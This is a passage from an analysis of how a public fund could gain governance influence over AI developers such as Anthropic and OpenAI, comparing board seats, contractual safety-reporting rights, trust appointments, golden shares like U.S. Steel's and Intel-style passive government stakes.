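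At Anthropic, a public fund could use a vote of outside shareholders to protect the trust. The charter and the trust agreement could require approval from holders of a majority of the Class A shares that the founders don't own before the trust's powers could be changed. The founders, the board and probably the trustees would have to accept this rule. The founders would give up little if they don't plan to weaken the trust. But the rule would protect the trust only from the founders acting without outside shareholders, who could still vote to weaken it if they wanted faster releases.

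### A board seat or an observer

Investors often get the right to nominate directors. ION Analytics reports that the law firm Freshfields reviewed 86 American listings from 2021 to 2025 in which a private equity firm or similar sponsor owned a large part of the company. In 87% of them, the sponsor had a contractual right to nominate directors, and most of those rights covered a majority of the board.

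But 90% of the companies were still controlled companies after listing, so the contracts mostly went to owners who could have elected the directors anyway. A pension fund with 1% of the stock lacks that bargaining power. A right to nominate also requires the company only to put a name on its list of candidates. At Meta or SpaceX, the fund would need the founder's promise to vote for its candidate, or a separate class of stock that elects one director by itself.

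An observer's place, like the one Microsoft briefly had at OpenAI, is easier to obtain because it carries no vote.

The main objection to a board seat is that the director would not work for the fund. Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, must keep its secrets, and cannot simply follow the instructions of whoever chose them. A director who learned that a model had failed a safety test could argue and vote for a delay, but could not warn the public on the fund's behalf. On a board of seven, that director would also need three other votes for a majority.

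### Safety reports by contract

A fund that joins a private funding round can ask for safety information in the same agreement that lets it see the company's accounts and budgets. The terms could include prompt notice of serious incidents, test results before a major release, and access for an outside evaluator. The company and the round's lead investors would have to agree.

Investors have won stronger rights over other matters. Wilson Sonsini warns companies preparing to list that consent rights granted in earlier funding rounds may let investors block the listing. No AI developer or public fund has disclosed an agreement that entitles an investor to safety reports. The nearest public precedent is OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, who can question senior staff every quarter but is not an investor.

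Whether a fund could get such terms depends on how badly the company needs its money. According to thezvi, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, before it sold any stock to the public. A fund offering another $1 billion would have had little leverage. It would have a better chance with OpenAI, which has struggled to complete its current round, until OpenAI lists.

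Contracts can also make existing promises enforceable. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company accepts evaluators who work inside it but makes any slowdown depend on the rest of the industry. An investor could ask for a contractual right to see the evaluators' findings and to be notified if the company ends the arrangement.

Listing complicates all of these rights. American securities rules generally stop a listed company from giving important information to one investor before the others, unless that investor agrees to keep it confidential. The investor then can't trade the shares while the information remains secret, which is awkward for a fund that buys and sells daily to track an index. The fund could let a separate team receive the reports, but that team could not tell the portfolio managers what it learned.

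A breach would also be hard to punish, because a fund that sued over a missing safety report would struggle to show that it had lost money.

### Public seats on Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's trustees elect four of its seven directors, so a say in choosing the trustees could give a public fund more influence than a large shareholding. Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and management.

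The trustees choose their own successors, so they could fill a vacancy with someone nominated by public funds without amending anything. Giving outsiders a permanent right to appoint a trustee would require amending the trust agreement, and the majority needed for that is unclear.

The United States has a precedent for public appointees on the board of a profit-making company, though not on a trust. Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation in 1962 with private shareholders and a 15-member board, and the president appointed three of the directors with the Senate's consent.

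The difficulty is deciding who should appoint trustees on the public's behalf. Trustees chosen by a president might favour the government's interests as a customer, and Anthropic has already refused Pentagon terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pension funds could choose them instead, but these funds owe their duty to pensioners and usually own shares in Anthropic's competitors. One or two public appointees would be a minority of the five trustees, but they could ask the company for information and see how the trust chose its directors, which the public cannot do now.

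### The golden share in U.S. Steel

A golden share gives its holder specific vetoes, whatever its economic value. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion in June 2025, the American government received one, which S&P Global describes as a single share of Class G preferred stock.

Fortune (2025) reported that the vetoes require U.S. Steel to get the president's consent before it moves its headquarters from Pittsburgh, changes its name, closes factories, transfers production or jobs abroad, or reincorporates overseas. In September the government used its share, which gives it no part of the profits, to stop the company from winding down work at its Granite City plant in Illinois. Fortune (2025) treated this as a further step in government control of industry.

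Nippon Steel agreed to a golden share because it could not complete the purchase without approval on national security grounds. An American AI developer needs no such approval to list its shares, and a pension fund has no power to grant or refuse it. A government could demand a golden share in return for a large contract, a loan or a licence. Otherwise the company's board and controlling shareholders would have to grant one voluntarily.

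Roosevelt Forward's *Beyond Statements* (2026) sets out the case for volunteering. Large American companies pledged nearly $50 billion towards racial equity in 2020, but several had begun to abandon their diversity commitments by 2024. Golden shares and purpose trusts last longer than such pledges because a new chief executive cannot drop them.

One objection is that whoever holds the share can use its vetoes for their own ends. The text that Spotlight PA (2025) quotes requires the consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards. The White House said that the share belonged to whoever was president, but the wording is specific to Trump. In *Letter of November 20, 2025*, Trump (2025) told the company that he holds the share himself. A president with such a share in Anthropic could refuse consent to something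 the company needed until it dropped its limits on military use.

The share may also be open to legal challenge. The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout With “Golden Share”* raises the possibility that shareholders will sue and that the arrangement stretches the law on reviewing foreign investment. Golden shares are well established, though, and the article cites older ones held by Britain in the defence company BAE Systems and by Brazil in the aircraft maker Embraer.

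Vetoes of this kind suit events that anyone can observe, such as moving an AI developer abroad, changing its stated mission or reducing the trust's powers. A veto over "unsafe" releases would need either an agreed test of safety or a body with expert staff and wide discretion, like the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases.

### The limits on the government's votes at Intel

Two months after the U.S. Steel deal, the government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel on almost the opposite terms. According to the announcement on Business Wire, the stake is passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights.

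Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the filing that describes the agreement, shows how little room the government has. The Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and for every proposal the board recommends, and against everything else. It may vote as it likes on three kinds of question:

- whether Intel should do something that would breach the agreement or the warrants that came with it;
- whether Intel should end or seriously damage its relationship with the government;
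- whether Intel should do something that would seriously impair its ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrants.

The government also does not have to vote in a way that breaks the law. These exceptions protect it as a party to the deal, but they would not let it support a shareholder proposal on safety or oppose a director against the board's advice.

The stake therefore weakens outside shareholders. If everyone votes and 9.9% of the votes automatically go against a proposal that the board rejects, the proposal needs 50/90.1, or about 55.5%, of the remaining votes. Intel warned investors that the agreement would reduce their influence over the choice of directors.

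The government may also have given up leverage. In return for shares, it gave Intel $8.87 billion that the company was due to receive under two federal programmes, and agreed to treat most of Intel's obligations under one of the funding agreements as discharged. It could have enforced those obligations by contract, but it must vote its shares as the board wishes.

The Intel deal also gave the government warrants to buy 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can exercise only if Intel's stake in its chipmaking foundry business falls below 51%. If the shares were then trading at $40, the government would gain about $4.8 billion at the other shareholders' expense. An AI developer could issue a public fund similar warrants that took effect if the developer ended outside safety testing or stripped the trust of its seats. The fund would not have to win a vote or prove a loss in court, although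 the two sides might still disagree about whether the event had happened.

### Proposals for a public wealth fund

In February 2025 Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to plan a federal sovereign wealth fund, with recommendations on funding, investment strategy and governance. The order did not specify voting rights and was not about AI companies in particular.

Senator Bernie Sanders made a much larger proposal on 1 June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), an American sovereign wealth fund would receive half the stock of big AI companies. Axios mentions no voting terms, and whether the fund had any power would depend on them. The table assumes that each company issues new ordinary one-vote shares until the fund owns half its equity.

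| Company | Fund's voting power | Controller's voting power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 46% | Page and Brin, 28% |
| Meta | 31% | Zuckerberg, 42% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 17% | Musk, 69% |
| Anthropic, general votes | 32% | Founder LLC, 50.1%, or about 54% with the founders' own shares |
| OpenAI, choosing directors | None | The Foundation, all |

A fund with half of the equity in each company would be the largest voter at Alphabet but could not win any vote at SpaceX. At OpenAI, it would have about 56% of the votes on removing a director, which is enough to block a removal but less than the two-thirds needed to approve one.

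If the companies issued non-voting stock instead, as Alphabet's charter already allows, the fund would own half of each company but could not elect any directors. Terms like Intel's, which would require the fund to support the board, could be even worse. At Meta, the fund's 31% of the votes would be added to Zuckerberg's 42%, so the board's recommendations would have 73% of the votes before any other shareholder voted.

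### What a 10% stake in Anthropic would decide

Anthropic has about 13 billion shares. To give a public fund 10% of its equity in new stock, it would have to issue roughly 1.45 billion more, worth $120 billion at the offer price.

Financial Express reports that each founder has 3.2% of the Class A stock after the offering and 1.6% of the total votes, which implies about 7.5 billion Class A shares. If the fund's shares were Class A, its voting power would be

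0.499 × 1.45 / (7.5 + 1.45) = 8.1%.

The founders would have 50.1% through Founder LLC and about 9% through their own shares.

| Matter | 10% as Class A | 10% as Class N | 10% as a new class with one board seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General votes | 8.1% | None | None, unless the charter adds them |
| Charter changes that harm the fund's own class | 16% of the class vote | About 21% of the class vote | The whole class vote |
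| A deadlock in Founder LLC | 16% of the deciding vote | None | None |
| The trust's four directors | None | None | None |
| Other directors | 8.1% of the vote | None | One director of the fund's choice |
| After the founders' share ends | 16% of the vote on three seats | None | The same one seat |

With Class A stock, the fund could not decide anything alone, but it could block a charter change that harmed Class A if holders of another 34% of the class opposed it or did not vote. Its position would improve if the founders' share ended. The founders have pledged to give most of their stock away, so the fund might by then be the largest voter, though it would still vote on only three seats.

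With Class N stock, the fund would be in the same position as Amazon and Google. If it sold the shares, only the buyer would gain the votes.

The new class would give the fund the most influence, provided the charter reserved one of the seven existing seats for it. If the fund took one of the three seats the founders now fill, the board would have four directors from the trust, two from the founders and one from the fund. The fund's director could not outvote the trust's four if they voted together, but could decide a vote in which they split. If the founders managed to keep the trust's fourth seat empty, the trust's three remaining directors would need only the fund director's vote to delay a model or dismiss the chief executive.

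The fund would also get much more information, because Delaware law entitles directors to inspect a company's books and records for purposes related to their position. The fund alone could block a charter change that abolished the seat, since the change would need the class's approval.

Both of Anthropic's controllers would have to agree to these terms, because creating the class would ordinarily require a charter amendment. The founders would be giving up one of their three seats, so they would want something valuable in return. It could be worth less than $120 billion, because a board seat doesn't have to come with 10% of the equity. The charter could attach the seat to a single share with no claim on profits, like the trust's.
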